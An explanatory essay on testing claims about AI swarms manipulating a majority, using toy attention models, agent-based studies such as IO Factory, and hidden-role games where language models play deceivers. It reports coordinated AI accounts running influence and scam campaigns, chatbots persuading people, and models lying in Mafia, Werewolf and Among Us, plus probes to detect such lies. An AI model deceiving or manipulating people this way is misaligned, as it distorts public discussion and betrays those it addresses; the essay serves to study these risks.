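# Testing claims about AI manipulation and collective human resistance with multi-agent simulations

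## What is being tested, and what does such a simulation contain?

Multi-agent simulations of AI manipulation are computer models in which a small group of artificial agents tries to steer a much larger group, while researchers observe whether the larger group notices and resists. Many are agent-based models, in which individual agents follow stated rules and the researcher observes the group outcome rather than assuming it. Researchers use simulations because testing a covert network of such agents on a real electorate would be unethical.

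A made-up case illustrates the claim under test. A town of 1,000 people lives below a dam that an engineer has just reported as unsafe. Each resident reads ten posts a day on the town's forum, and in a normal week four of the ten are about the dam. One operator then opens 50 accounts, each run by an AI model posing as a neighbour, and uses them to start a quarrel about parking. Two weeks later, only one in ten of the posts a resident reads is about the dam. The town needs 600 signatures by day 30 to force a repair, and it will miss the deadline unless enough residents notice what has happened and bring the discussion back to the dam.

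The 50 accounts are a strategic minority, which is a small set of agents that pursue a goal of their own by choosing whom to address and what to say. Attention is the share of an agent's limited contacts, messages or time that goes to a given topic or source. In the town, it fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Collective resistance is anything the majority does, coordinated or not, that keeps the minority from reaching its goal.

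### The worry, and the evidence for it

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, is the fullest recent statement of the worry about AI manipulation. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memory. The agents coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time to people and platforms, need very little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older botnets posted repetitive content, and detectors caught them by looking for accounts too similar to be independent. Swarm accounts could write in different styles and post at different times, which would defeat that test.

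The article discusses the harm of false consensus most. A swarm seeds one story in many separate communities, and readers who see apparently unconnected people agreeing adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. The article also describes a harm closer to the dam, in which cheap machine-written chatter fills the feeds, human conversation gets harder to find, and people drift away from public discussion.

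The best-measured case in the article involves human operators, and it counts against the article's claims about manipulation. During the 2016 Twitter campaign of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the study that Schroeder and colleagues cite detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take the case to show that cost and speed limit human operators, and that AI could remove those limits. That may be right, but the finding also fits another explanation, that posts from strangers rarely move voters, whoever writes them. For AI itself, the article cites laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, and deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but neither involves a swarm.

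Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026) describes a real network of over a thousand AI-driven accounts that a co-author's team found promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter in mid-2023. The team spotted them only because the operators had failed to filter out posts in which ChatGPT refused a request. These "fox8" accounts held realistic conversations with one another, which led Twitter's recommendation algorithm to spread their posts. This is decent evidence that coordinated AI accounts can gain exposure, but it doesn't show whether they changed readers' minds.

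The authors only predict what a full swarm would do to a democracy, and they call the harms "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward coordinated messages and engagement over authenticity. Little had changed by October, when Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and models producing content in volume.

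Campaigns of that mixed sort exist. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that the company banned. According to the news outlet WDBO, Anthropic outlined nine cases in which groups created hundreds of ordinary-looking accounts to amplify one political view. These reports establish that operators use the tools, but not that the campaigns work. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) is about right in saying that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. *The New Influence War*, a summary of the *Science* article by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, loses this distinction between use and effect when it moves from AI-generated propaganda in the Taiwanese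 and Indian elections to the conclusion that the swarm threat is "already here".

This gap is the reason for simulating. Schroeder and colleagues suggest in *Science* that agent-based simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave, since defenders cannot inspect an attacker's decision-making. That seems too strong. AI companies can observe some campaigns as they develop on their own services, though not those that run on openly available models. And a simulated swarm has whatever decision-making its builders gave it, so its behavior partly reflects their guesses.

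### Attention, belief and action

If the parking quarrel works and attention to the dam falls to 0.1, a resident may still say, when asked, that the dam is unsafe. Her belief hasn't changed, but the petition can still fail because nothing reminds her to sign it. One neighbour might read about the dam every day and become convinced that the engineer is wrong. Another might read about it, believe the engineer and still not get round to signing. Simple models often give each agent a single number that readers can interpret as attention, belief or action, so the simulated town needs a separate measure for each.

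A study that measures only persuasion will miss distraction, because a distraction campaign can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. Schroeder and colleagues, in their work on Africa, describe campaigns that aim to exhaust people or draw them away from consequential issues by flooding a channel with sensational claims and commentary.

Exposure is also a poor guide to belief. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social platform on which AI operators campaign among artificial civilians, and records reach, topics of conversation and attitudes separately. One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Compared with a run without the campaign, these attitudes rose by 0.130 and 0.132 points on a scale from 0 to 10, yet civilians mentioned Russia in 2.9% of their posts and insect-eating in only 1.0%. A separate campaign against trust in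 public institutions reached the same share of civilians, about 49%, but shifted the attitude by 0.336 points. The two campaigns differ in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but someone who knew only their reach would have predicted equal effects.

By the end of the institutions campaign, 42.6% of civilians' posts touched on the target topic. Topics were not counted in the comparison runs, so nobody can tell how much of that share the campaign caused. This limits any claim about distraction.

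Persuasion can also affect real people's beliefs and actions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 participants. Chatbots tried to change participants' opinions in some conversations, and in others to get them to act, for example by signing a real petition or giving money to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the team found no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Supplying information drove the changes in attitude, but the team found no evidence that it drove the changes in behaviour. All eight strategies designed to prompt action were better at prompting it than the best strategy for changing minds.

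*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI moved attitudes 5.9 percentage points further than the canvassers did, and its advantage extended to donations of real money. This result is compatible with the seemingly contrary finding discussed earlier, because a system can be good at both changing minds and prompting action even if its success at one does not help predict its success at the other. A simulation therefore cannot use a drop in simulated belief as a proxy for a drop in signatures, and must include signatures to support claims about them.

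### Four kinds of claim

"A few AI agents can distract a majority" can mean at least four things, and they need very different support. In terms of the town:

- *Fifty accounts can stop the petition.* One run in which it happens is enough, provided that the program does what its description says and that the rules did not force the result. This is the cheapest claim to establish, and it refutes only someone who thought the thing impossible.
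- *The petition fails once the accounts exceed 5% of the forum.* This claim concerns a threshold. (The best-studied kind is the tipping threshold, the minority share above which the whole population switches to the minority's position.) It takes runs at many shares, with many random starts at each, and a check on whether the threshold stays put when other numbers change.
- *Labelling suspicious accounts works better than limiting how often anyone may post.* Here researchers need the same town and the same attackers under each defence. They also need attackers who can respond. Schroeder and colleagues expect real operators to train swarms to imitate genuine grassroots movements, so a defence that beats a script may do much worse against an opponent that learns.
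- *Fifty accounts would stop a petition in a real town.* This requires validation, meaning evidence that the model matches the part of the world it represents, together with field data on how many such accounts exist, who sees them and what those people do next. More runs of the same program cannot supply any of it.

Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each campaign, and all three attitude shifts had p-values below 0.001. Chance differences between runs are therefore an unlikely explanation for the shifts. But statistical significance in a simulation does not show how people would react, and the team says clearly that its figures do not estimate real-world persuasion.

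### The parts of a simulation

Any simulation of this kind has to specify seven things. The table compares the invented town with the main runs of IO Factory.

| Part | The town below the dam | IO Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 residents and 50 covert accounts | 10,000 civilians, 1,000 campaign operators and a manager that never posts |
| Information | Residents cannot tell which accounts are fake | Civilians see what feeds, searches and trends bring them; operators also receive private guidance |
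| Network | One forum, open to all | A graph of who follows whom, plus search and other discovery routes |
| Permitted moves | Read ten posts a day, write, sign | Post, comment, react, follow, search; the phase of the campaign limits what operators may do |
| Goals | Residents want the repair; the accounts want fewer than 600 signatures | Operators push an attitude up or down; civilians act from an assigned persona |
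| Stopping rule | Day 30 | The end of a ten-phase campaign cycle |
| Outcome measure | Attention, belief and signatures, each counted separately | Change in civilians' attitudes beyond the change in a matched run without the campaign |

Some entries are rules, the structural choices in a model, such as who may speak to whom or what counts as winning. Others are parameters, numbers that a researcher can vary while the rules stay fixed, such as the 50 accounts and the ten posts a day. One rule is that residents cannot expel an account, which removes one form of resistance before the run begins. The stopping rule can matter as much, because a simulation that ends on day 30 records a defeat even if the residents would have recovered on day 40.

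Between the moves and the outcome sits one more choice, which descriptions of results tend to pass over: how a message changes the agent who reads it. In IO Factory a post has no effect until a civilian encounters it and a language model acting as judge has rated it. The program then changes that civilian's attitude by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where p is the judged persuasiveness of the post, τ the civilian's trust in its source, u a personal weight, r a discount for repeated exposure, λ the rate at which this attitude can change, d the direction in which the post points and γ the judge's confidence. Because the terms multiply, a zero anywhere stops the effect: a source with no trust moves nobody. As long as the weights are not negative, though, a post that the judge reads as favourable can never push a civilian the other way. So it is no great discovery that the campaigns moved attitudes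 in the intended direction. The informative part is how far the attitudes moved and by what route.

In the reported runs, civilians also have no joint task like the petition. The runs provide evidence about persuasion, but almost none about whether a majority can recover.

### Who plays

Four kinds of player can fill the roles, in any mixture.

Fixed-rule agents follow a formula the programmer wrote, such as "sign once three neighbours have signed". The simplest is the committed agent, which never changes its position. It need not plan or adapt, so results about committed agents do not necessarily apply to a strategic minority.

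Reinforcement learners start without a strategy and adjust their behaviour over many repetitions to increase a numerical reward. They can find tactics that the programmer never thought of, including ones that exploit a quirk of the simulation and would be useless outside it.

Language-model agents are simulated people or bots whose messages and choices come from a prompted large language model. Unlike agents that follow formulas, they can argue, flatter and change the subject in ordinary prose, but they also have whatever habits the model acquired in training. Olejnik and colleagues used a single model, Gemma 4 31B, for their reported runs, so the same model wrote the campaign's posts and judged how persuasive they were.

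Human players take part in a game or a mock social feed, alone or alongside artificial agents. Researchers don't need to model their reactions, but human players are few, expensive to recruit, and usually know they are in a study.

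## How can the choice of rules decide the outcome?

Two simulations with the same agents and the same numbers can fit the same one-sentence description and still produce different winners. The made-up game below, which uses fixed-rule agents, is enough to show how this happens. Its numbers are not estimates of anything real.

### A small attention game

A share x of the majority pays attention to a threat, such as the unsafe dam, and x starts at 1. A strategic minority makes up a share m of the population. Each round, it distracts each attentive person with probability d = c·m, where c is the minority's reach. If m = 0.05 and c = 4, then d = 0.2, so one attentive person in five stops paying attention to the dam each round. Resistance succeeds if x stays above a threshold θ.

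This leaves open how people come back. Under rule A they return on their own, each with probability r per round, perhaps because they drive past the dam. The change in x over one round is

Δx = r·(1 − x) − d·x

and x settles at the value x* where the people returning exactly replace the people leaving:

r·(1 − x*) = d·x*, so x* = r / (r + d)

With r = 0.3, x* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.60. Attention falls to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65 in the first three rounds and then levels off.

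Under rule B people return only when others draw them back. The chance of returning is s·x, so reminders become rarer as fewer people attend:

Δx = s·x·(1 − x) − d·x

This is zero when x = 0, or when s·(1 − x) = d, which gives x* = 1 − d/s. If d is at least as large as s, only x = 0 remains. With s = 0.3 and d = 0.2, x* = 1 − 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the majority wins under rule A and loses under rule B, although a programmer could describe either rule as "distracted people return at a rate of 0.3".

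Raising the reach from 4 to 6 makes d = 0.3. Rule A then gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50, while rule B gives 1 − 0.3/0.3 = 0. (The collapse is slow when d exactly equals s. About 13% still attend after 20 rounds and 3% after 100, so a short run could miss it.)

With the reach back at 4, attention under rule B dies out once the minority reaches 7.5% of the population, the point where 4m = 0.3. Under rule A, attention declines smoothly as the minority grows, with no critical size. Whether a researcher reports a threshold for takeover therefore depends on which rule they programmed.

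Rule B is the standard SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model of contagion, in which people catch a disease from one another, recover and can catch it again. Attention to the dam corresponds to infection, and the minority's diversions correspond to recovery. *Steady-state analysis of networked epidemic models* (2023) gives the long-run infected share as 1 − γ/β, where β is the infection rate and γ is the recovery rate. This matches rule B with β = s and γ = d. *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021), a survey of such models, describes the same two outcomes, with the infection dying out below a point called the epidemic threshold and persisting above it.

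The threshold depends on details of the rule. *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* (Hill, Rand and colleagues, 2010) adds spontaneous uptake to the SIS model, because people can pick up a habit or an idea without catching it from anyone. This removes the threshold. *Epidemic extinction in a generalized susceptible-infected-susceptible model* (2016) makes infection harder instead, by requiring two or more infected contacts for each new infection. Zero infections is then a stable outcome, however contagious the infection is. The table applies both changes to the attention game.

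| How diverted people return | x* with reach 4 | x* with reach 6 |
|---|---|---|
| On their own, with probability 0.3 (rule A) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Through others, with probability 0.3·x (rule B) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Through others as in rule B, plus a 1% chance of returning alone | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Only after reminders from two people, with probability 0.3·x² | 0 | 0 |

If people have a 1% chance of remembering the dam unprompted, a sixth of the town keeps paying attention, whereas without that chance attention collapses completely. Under the two-reminder rule, the outcome also depends on how many people are paying attention at the start. With a reach of only 1, attention settles at 79% of the town if more than 21% start out paying attention, and dies out if fewer do.

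Data on people can sometimes show which row is right. Hill and colleagues used decades of records from the Framingham Heart Study to separate the two routes to obesity. They estimated that a person's yearly risk of becoming obese was 2%, plus half a percentage point for each obese contact. A simulation of attention would need a similar estimate of how people return to a neglected topic.

### Learning and the deadline

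Rule C adds learning to rule A. Each time a diverted person returns, there is a 0.1 probability that the minority can never divert that person again. The majority now has three parts: a share v that attends but is still vulnerable, a share b that is diverted, and a share i that is immune. With d = 0.2 and r = 0.3, 30% of the diverted people return each round. A tenth of those (0.03 of b) become immune and the rest (0.27 of b) become vulnerable again:

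- next v = 0.8·v + 0.27·b
- next b = 0.2·v + 0.7·b
- next i = i + 0.03·b

Attention is x = v + i, or 1 − b. Starting from v = 1, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Diverted (b) | Immune (i) | Attention (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Attention is lowest in round 6, then rises as immunity spreads, and passes 0.75 in round 43. If θ = 0.75 and the score depends on the last round, a 20-round game is a defeat and a 100-round game is a success, even though the people and the attackers are the same in both.

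That verdict also relies on an unstated change to the win condition. Originally, resistance succeeded if x "stays above" θ. Read literally, this makes every game longer than one round a defeat, because attention has already dropped to 0.70 in round 2. Scoring the average over all 100 rounds instead gives 0.76, a narrow success. Each rule suits some real situation. The final count matters for a petition with a deadline, while the literal "stays above" rule suits a dam that must be watched every night, because a single unwatched night is a failure.

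### Which side each choice favours

Every simulation of a strategic minority has to settle the choices below, and a paper may settle some of them without comment.

| Choice | Favours the minority | Favours the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Win condition | A single lapse in attention is a defeat | The majority may recover before scoring |
| Deadline | Early if the majority learns slowly, late if its vigilance fades | Late if it learns slowly, early if its vigilance fades |
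| Who may adapt | Only the minority changes tactics | Only the majority learns |
| Who pays for messages | Manipulation is free and warnings are costly | Manipulation is costly and warnings are free |
| Detection of deception | Nobody can tell who is manipulating | Someone can find out and safely pass it on |
| Talk within the majority | Members act alone, or need others to remind them | Members can pool what they know |

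The win condition can strongly affect who wins the party game Mafia, in which a secret minority eliminates players by night and the whole group votes someone out by day. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) counts the game as lost once the innocent players are no longer a majority. With four players and one mafioso, the group has a 1 in 4 chance of voting out the right person. If it misses, the mafioso removes another player and only one innocent is left, so the Mafia wins 75% of the time. An earlier analysis by Piotr Migdał used a slightly different win criterion, which halves the Mafia's chance for every even number of players, here to 37.5%.

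The permitted moves also affect the outcome. Brand shows that the four players do better if they may decline to vote on the first day. The mafioso then removes one player, three remain, and the group has a 1 in 3 chance of winning instead of 1 in 4. Under the usual rules, players must eliminate someone on the first day even if they would rather wait.

**Deadline.** A late deadline helped the majority under rule C because its advantage accumulated, but more time can also hurt the majority. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 agents who could cheat for a private gain and punish the cheats they saw. He added a "metanorm", under which agents also punished those who had let a cheat go. The norm against cheating held in all five of his runs, each 100 generations long. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times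 for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When cheating is rare, agents seldom see it, and those who fail to punish it seldom get caught. Agents gradually become less ready to punish, so later cheating goes unpunished. A model of vigilance against manipulation could easily behave the same way.

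**Who may adapt.** Rule C lets only the majority learn, and makes what it learns permanent. Since immune people never leave the immune group, everyone ends up in it, and the majority wins eventually against an attack of any strength. Suppose instead that the minority keeps changing its tactics, so that each immune person becomes vulnerable again with probability w per round. In the steady state, the flows balance when v = 1.5·b and i = 0.03·b/w. The three shares add up to 1, so

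b* = 1 / (2.5 + 0.03/w)

With w = 0.05, b* = 1/3.1 = 0.32 and attention settles at 0.68. This is below θ = 0.75, so the result is a defeat however long the game lasts. The break-even point is w = 0.02. The outcome therefore depends on how fast each side learns, and a simulation that prevents one side from learning, whether the attackers or the defenders (who do learn in some published work), largely decides the outcome in advance.

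**Limits on messages.** In the attention game, the rules don't limit the minority's total number of messages, so doubling the number of accounts doubles d to 0.4. Attention then falls to 0.43 under rule A and to zero under rule B. If the accounts had to share a fixed number of messages, doubling the number of accounts would halve the reach of each one, and d would stay at 0.2.

How much members of the majority lose by warning others matters because whoever gives the warning bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit. In Axelrod's game without the metanorm, punishers lost 2 points each time they punished a cheat, and Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm almost always collapsed. *Replication, Replication and Replication* (Edmonds and Hales, 2003) re-examined a model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod in which agents can help others at their own expense. When the helper lost 0.1 to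 give a benefit of 1.0, agents helped in 73.6% of encounters. The rate was 60.1% when the helper lost 0.4, but only 2.2% when the helper lost 0.6. Two designers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about solidarity if one set the loss from speaking up at 0.3 and the other set it at 0.6.

**Detection of deception.** If moderators find and remove each hostile account with probability 0.1 per round, and the operators can't replace it, more than half the accounts are gone after seven rounds. As removals continue, d shrinks towards zero, and under rule A attention returns to 1. If the operators can replace accounts at once, the same rate of detection leaves d unchanged.

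Detection can have a large effect on who wins the game Mafia. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, proved that when nobody can investigate, a mafia whose size is about the square root of the population has a fair chance of winning. That is on the order of 100 members in a population of 10,000. With one detective, who can check one player per round, the mafia needs a fixed fraction of the whole population for an even contest.

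How often the uninformed side acts has a similar effect. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if this side acts in a fraction α of the rounds, the even point is the population raised to the power α, and Yao's *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) offers a proof for games without detectives. With 10,000 players, cutting that side's share of rounds from a half to a quarter would lower the even point from around 100 to around 10.

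**Talk within the majority.** The detective's knowledge is of little use to the majority if sharing it gets the detective killed the next night. Braverman and colleagues therefore had to assume that players can vote anonymously and exchange private messages. Brand gets the same protection from cryptography. Players first publish messages without revealing the senders, which lets the detective distribute a random ordering of the players in encrypted pieces. The group votes people out from the front of the list while the detective checks people from the back, so the group never votes out someone already cleared. With 101 players, a lone mafioso wins about 12% of games when there is no detective, and about 1% under this scheme if the pattern Brand conjectures for large groups holds. Most of that gain would probably disappear in a simulation that included a detective but allowed only public,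 signed messages.

Ordinary conversation can help as well, though it also gives the deceiver a chance to mislead the other players. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had language models play a murder mystery with and without a discussion before the vote. Discussion raised the share of games in which players banished the killer from 33% to 55% for GPT-3 Curie, and from 32% to 43% for GPT-3.5. With 100 games per condition, chance could explain the smaller gain. Curie players who had seen the murder voted correctly 82% of the time without discussion but only 70% with it, because the killer talked some of them out of what they had seen. These are old models, and the balance between these effects may differ with current ones.

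The attention game has the same ambiguity. If people return on their own and also remind each other, with r and s both at 0.3, attention settles at 0.72, compared with 0.60 without reminders. If reminders are the only way back, it settles at 0.33. Letting the majority talk therefore helps it when talk adds to what individuals would do anyway, but leaves it fragile when talk replaces it.

### Building in a conclusion by accident

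The choice of rules can decide the outcome even when the designer is unbiased. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) distinguish a model's core assumptions, which its designer thinks are important, from its accessory assumptions, which are there only because the program won't run without them. An artefact is a result that comes from an accessory assumption the designer wrongly believes is harmless. In one of their examples, a pattern appears when agents live on a grid of squares but not on a grid of hexagons.

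In the attention game, the core assumption might be that distracted people can return. The choice between rules A and B might be an accessory assumption, made quickly because the programmer already had an epidemic model. The program would do exactly what the designer intended, so checking the code would not reveal the designer's mistake about what caused the result.

The best example is the model that Edmonds and Hales re-examined. Each agent carries a number as a tag and helps another agent if their tags differ by no more than its own tolerance. Riolo and colleagues concluded that helping those who are "sufficiently similar" can sustain cooperation. Edmonds and Hales changed "less than or equal to" into "less than", so a difference equal to the tolerance no longer counted, and helping fell from over 70% to zero. Under the original rule, even an agent with zero tolerance had to help exact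 copies of itself, and this forced help among clones, much more than similarity, had produced the cooperation.

They also found that the published description did not say what happens when two agents tie in the contest to reproduce. With two encounters per generation, agents helped 4.4% of the time when the program gave ties to the agent it had picked first, and 42.6% of the time when it settled them at random. A reader of the original article would be unlikely to ask about ties.

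A modelling choice made by convention can decide the outcome, just as an overlooked one can. Axelrod's agents reproduced according to how far they scored above or below the average. Galan and Izquierdo tried three other rules for letting successful agents multiply, each as faithful to that idea as Axelrod's. Under one of these rules, which picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score, the norm collapsed quickly and almost certainly for good.

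A rule can make one conclusion impossible to reach. Under rule A with r = 0.3, even a minority that diverts every attending person in every round (d = 1) leaves attention at 0.3/1.3 = 0.23. A researcher could vary c and m over every possible value, find that attention never collapses, and call the result robust, even though the return rule guarantees it.

Researchers can guard against this by writing down the other rules that fit the same description and running them with the same numbers before claiming a winner. In the attention game, whether the majority wins depends on which return rule the programmer chose. The more modest finding, that a larger reach never raises the level at which attention settles, holds whether people return alone, through one other person or through two.

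## What do hidden-role games show about an informed minority?

Mafia, also known as Werewolf, is a party game that sets an informed minority, the mafia, against an uninformed majority, the citizens. Dimitry Davidoff designed it in 1986. The mafiosi know one another, while each citizen knows only their own role. The mafia secretly kills a player each night, and all surviving players vote openly each day to eliminate one. The citizens win when no mafiosi are left, and the mafia wins when it makes up half of the surviving players.

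The rules of Mafia are simple enough that mathematicians have calculated how often each side should win. Their calculations assume that mafiosi never give themselves away, which is a poor assumption when language models play.

### One mafioso

Suppose there is one mafioso, nobody has special powers and the day vote picks a player at random. Let C(n) be the citizens' chance of winning when a day begins with n players. The vote hits the mafioso with probability 1/n, and the citizens win. Otherwise the vote has removed a citizen, the mafioso kills another that night, and the next day begins with n − 2 players:

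C(n) = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · C(n − 2), with C(1) = C(2) = 0

The two zeros are the parity rule. The first few values follow directly:

- C(3) = 1/3
- C(4) = 1/4
- C(5) = 1/5 + 4/5 · 1/3 = 7/15
- C(6) = 1/6 + 5/6 · 1/4 = 3/8

Adding a fourth player on the citizens' side cuts the citizens' chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/4. Each full round removes two people, so groups of three and four both get one vote, and groups of five and six both get two. The extra citizen in an even-sized group adds one more innocent person who could be voted out, without giving the group another vote.

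Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, found a similar zigzag under a different tie rule. When one mafioso and one citizen are left, a coin toss decides which of them the vote removes. This gives even-sized groups an extra chance at the end, so the odd-sized groups are at a disadvantage. Citizens have a 62.5% chance of winning in a group of four, and adding five more citizens lowers it to 59.4%. Where the tie rule penalizes even-sized groups instead, as in Brand's analysis, the option of skipping the first vote removes the penalty for all of them, not only for groups of four.

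| Players | Votes before parity | Citizens win, standard rule | Citizens win, skipping allowed | Citizens win, Migdał's tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 33% | 63% |
| 5 | 2 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 6 | 2 | 38% | 47% | 69% |
| 7 | 3 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 8 | 3 | 45% | 54% | 73% |

Braverman and colleagues proved that citizens without a detective can't do better than voting at random. The mafiosi can copy anything the citizens do in public, so the citizens can't tell from the discussion who is who. The citizens can guarantee a random choice by calling out numbers simultaneously and using the sum to pick a player. The proof applies only if behaviour carries no clues. Migdał's model also assumes this, so nobody in it turns red when accused.

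### Why the square root, and why a detective changes it

With several mafiosi, each round removes two players, one by vote and one by a night killing. The vote eliminates a mafioso with probability equal to the mafia's share of the players, and the night killing never does. So when the population shrinks by 1%, the mafia shrinks by about 0.5% on average. In Migdał's continuous approximation, if M mafiosi start among R players, about M·√(r/R) of them are left when r players remain.

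In a game that starts with 100 mafiosi among 10,000 players, about 50 mafiosi are left when 2,500 players remain, about 10 when 100 remain, and about two when four remain, which is parity. A mafia that started at 1% of the players therefore reaches parity only when a handful of people are left, and luck decides the last few votes. A much larger mafia would reach parity long before that, and a much smaller one would usually be eliminated first.

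Braverman and colleagues make this exact with a theorem about a mafia of η√R members among R players. For any fixed η, the mafia's chance of winning stays bounded away from 0 and 1 however large the population gets. That chance approaches 1 as η grows and 0 as η shrinks. In their simulations, the two sides were evenly matched when the mafia had about 0.643√R members, so the share it needs falls from 0.64% of 10,000 players (64 mafiosi) to 0.064% of a million (643 mafiosi).

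The mafia's strength comes mostly from the night killings rather than from deception. Without them, a lone mafioso facing random votes wins only by being one of the last two players, which has probability 2/n. With 101 players that is 2%, against about 12% in the ordinary game. The mafiosi's private knowledge matters because it lets them target citizens. Nobody in the model persuades anyone, so the square-root result can't be used to estimate how many persuasive accounts could sway a town.

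With one detective in the game, the square root no longer applies, and the mafia needs a fixed fraction of the population for an even contest. (Braverman and colleagues' proof that the citizens keep a real chance covers mafias below 1/49 of the population, or about 2%.) The detective could not produce this effect just by exposing mafiosi. If the mafia is 5% of a million people, a detective with a typical lifespan might check half of its 50,000 members before dying. The other 25,000 would still be far above the 643 needed for an even contest without a detective.

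Finding out who is innocent works better. In the strategy that Braverman and colleagues analyse, the detective checks people at random and lists the citizens he clears. He sends the list privately to everyone on it, then asks the group to vote him out. His death reveals his role, which proves that the list is genuine. The cleared citizens now know one another, as the mafiosi do, and agree in secret on whom to vote out next.

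With 100 mafiosi among 10,000 players, the detective would work for 1,000 rounds. His risk of dying before then is about 20% by the paper's bound. About 800 of the citizens he has cleared should still be alive at that point, giving the citizens an informed group about eight times the size of the mafia. The detective checks only one player per round, but a larger population makes the game longer, so the number of cleared citizens grows in proportion to the population. The mafia would have to grow in the same proportion to keep up.

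This relies on private messages and on the detective being able to prove who he is. If the detective can only speak in public, the paper's guarantee is much weaker, with the citizens winning with a probability of at least 1/108 against a mafia below 1/72 of the population. Brand's near-certain win for the citizens relies on there being only one mafioso, who cannot pose as both a citizen and a detective. Two mafiosi can split those roles, and the citizens then have to decide which detective to believe.

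### Language models as players

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to that decision. Its game, Mini-Mafia, has four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the first night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote once. The remaining villager has to choose between believing the detective, who knows the truth, and the mafioso, who denies it.

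Ten models played 14,000 games, and the mafioso won 35.4% of them even though the detective knew for certain who the mafioso was. A mafioso who mirrored the detective's claims perfectly would leave the villager guessing and so win half the time, so these mafiosi did reveal something. Some detectives often didn't share what they knew. Llama 3.1 8B kept its role secret in 69.9% of games, whereas GPT-5 Mini announced it in the first round in 99.8%. Villagers also differed in how well they judged the competing claims. Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, which is no better than chance. Detectives won 71.7% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall.

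Costa and Vicente summarise all this in one formula,

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

where p is the mafioso's chance of winning, logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at disclosing and v the villager's sensitivity to the difference. They report that it predicts unseen combinations of models with 76.6% less squared error than always guessing 50%. That baseline is easy to beat, since the mafioso's average was 35.4%. By the paper's own figures, always guessing 35.4% would have had an error of about 0.010, compared with 0.031 for guessing 50% and 0.007 for the formula. The formula does predict something, but its advantage over the simple average is closer to a quarter.

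Longer games give deceivers more opportunities to deceive. In Foaster's Werewolf tournament, seven models played a round-robin with ten matches per pair. Each game had two wolves and four villagers, including a Seer, who checks a player every night, and a Witch, who can save one player and kill one. The players also elected a mayor to break ties. GPT-5 came first by a clear margin.

In two of the published excerpts, a detective without proof failed to persuade the other villagers. In one, the Seer correctly named a wolf played by Grok 4. The wolf replied that he was the real Seer and that she was the wolf, and the last villager believed him. In the other, a Seer exposed the newly elected mayor on the first day. The mayor called the accusation rushed and divisive, and the village voted the Seer out. Wolves also revealed themselves by mistake. One, played by Kimi-K2, discussed why the wolves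 had attacked a particular player, when only the wolves and the Witch could have known about the attack.

These are selected highlights, so they don't show how often such bluffs work. The page is also inconsistent about when wolves win, which matters in small games. In one place they win when they equal the villagers in number, and in another only when they outnumber them. One of the example games continues with two wolves facing two villagers.

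Among Us adds physical action. Crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while impostors secretly kill them, and play stops for meetings where players accuse each other and vote. Players can therefore deceive through actions as well as words, as *Lies We Can See* (2026) notes. In 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built a version for language models as a sandbox for studying deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which studies how to detect deception with probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activity), used meeting statements by seven models from this sandbox. A judge model compared each statement with what the speaker knew. Crewmates lied so rarely that the paper had to create its 1,616 examples of lying crewmates by instructing models to say something false. A lie is therefore strong evidence of an enemy in this game, but would not be on a real forum, where people lie for many reasons.

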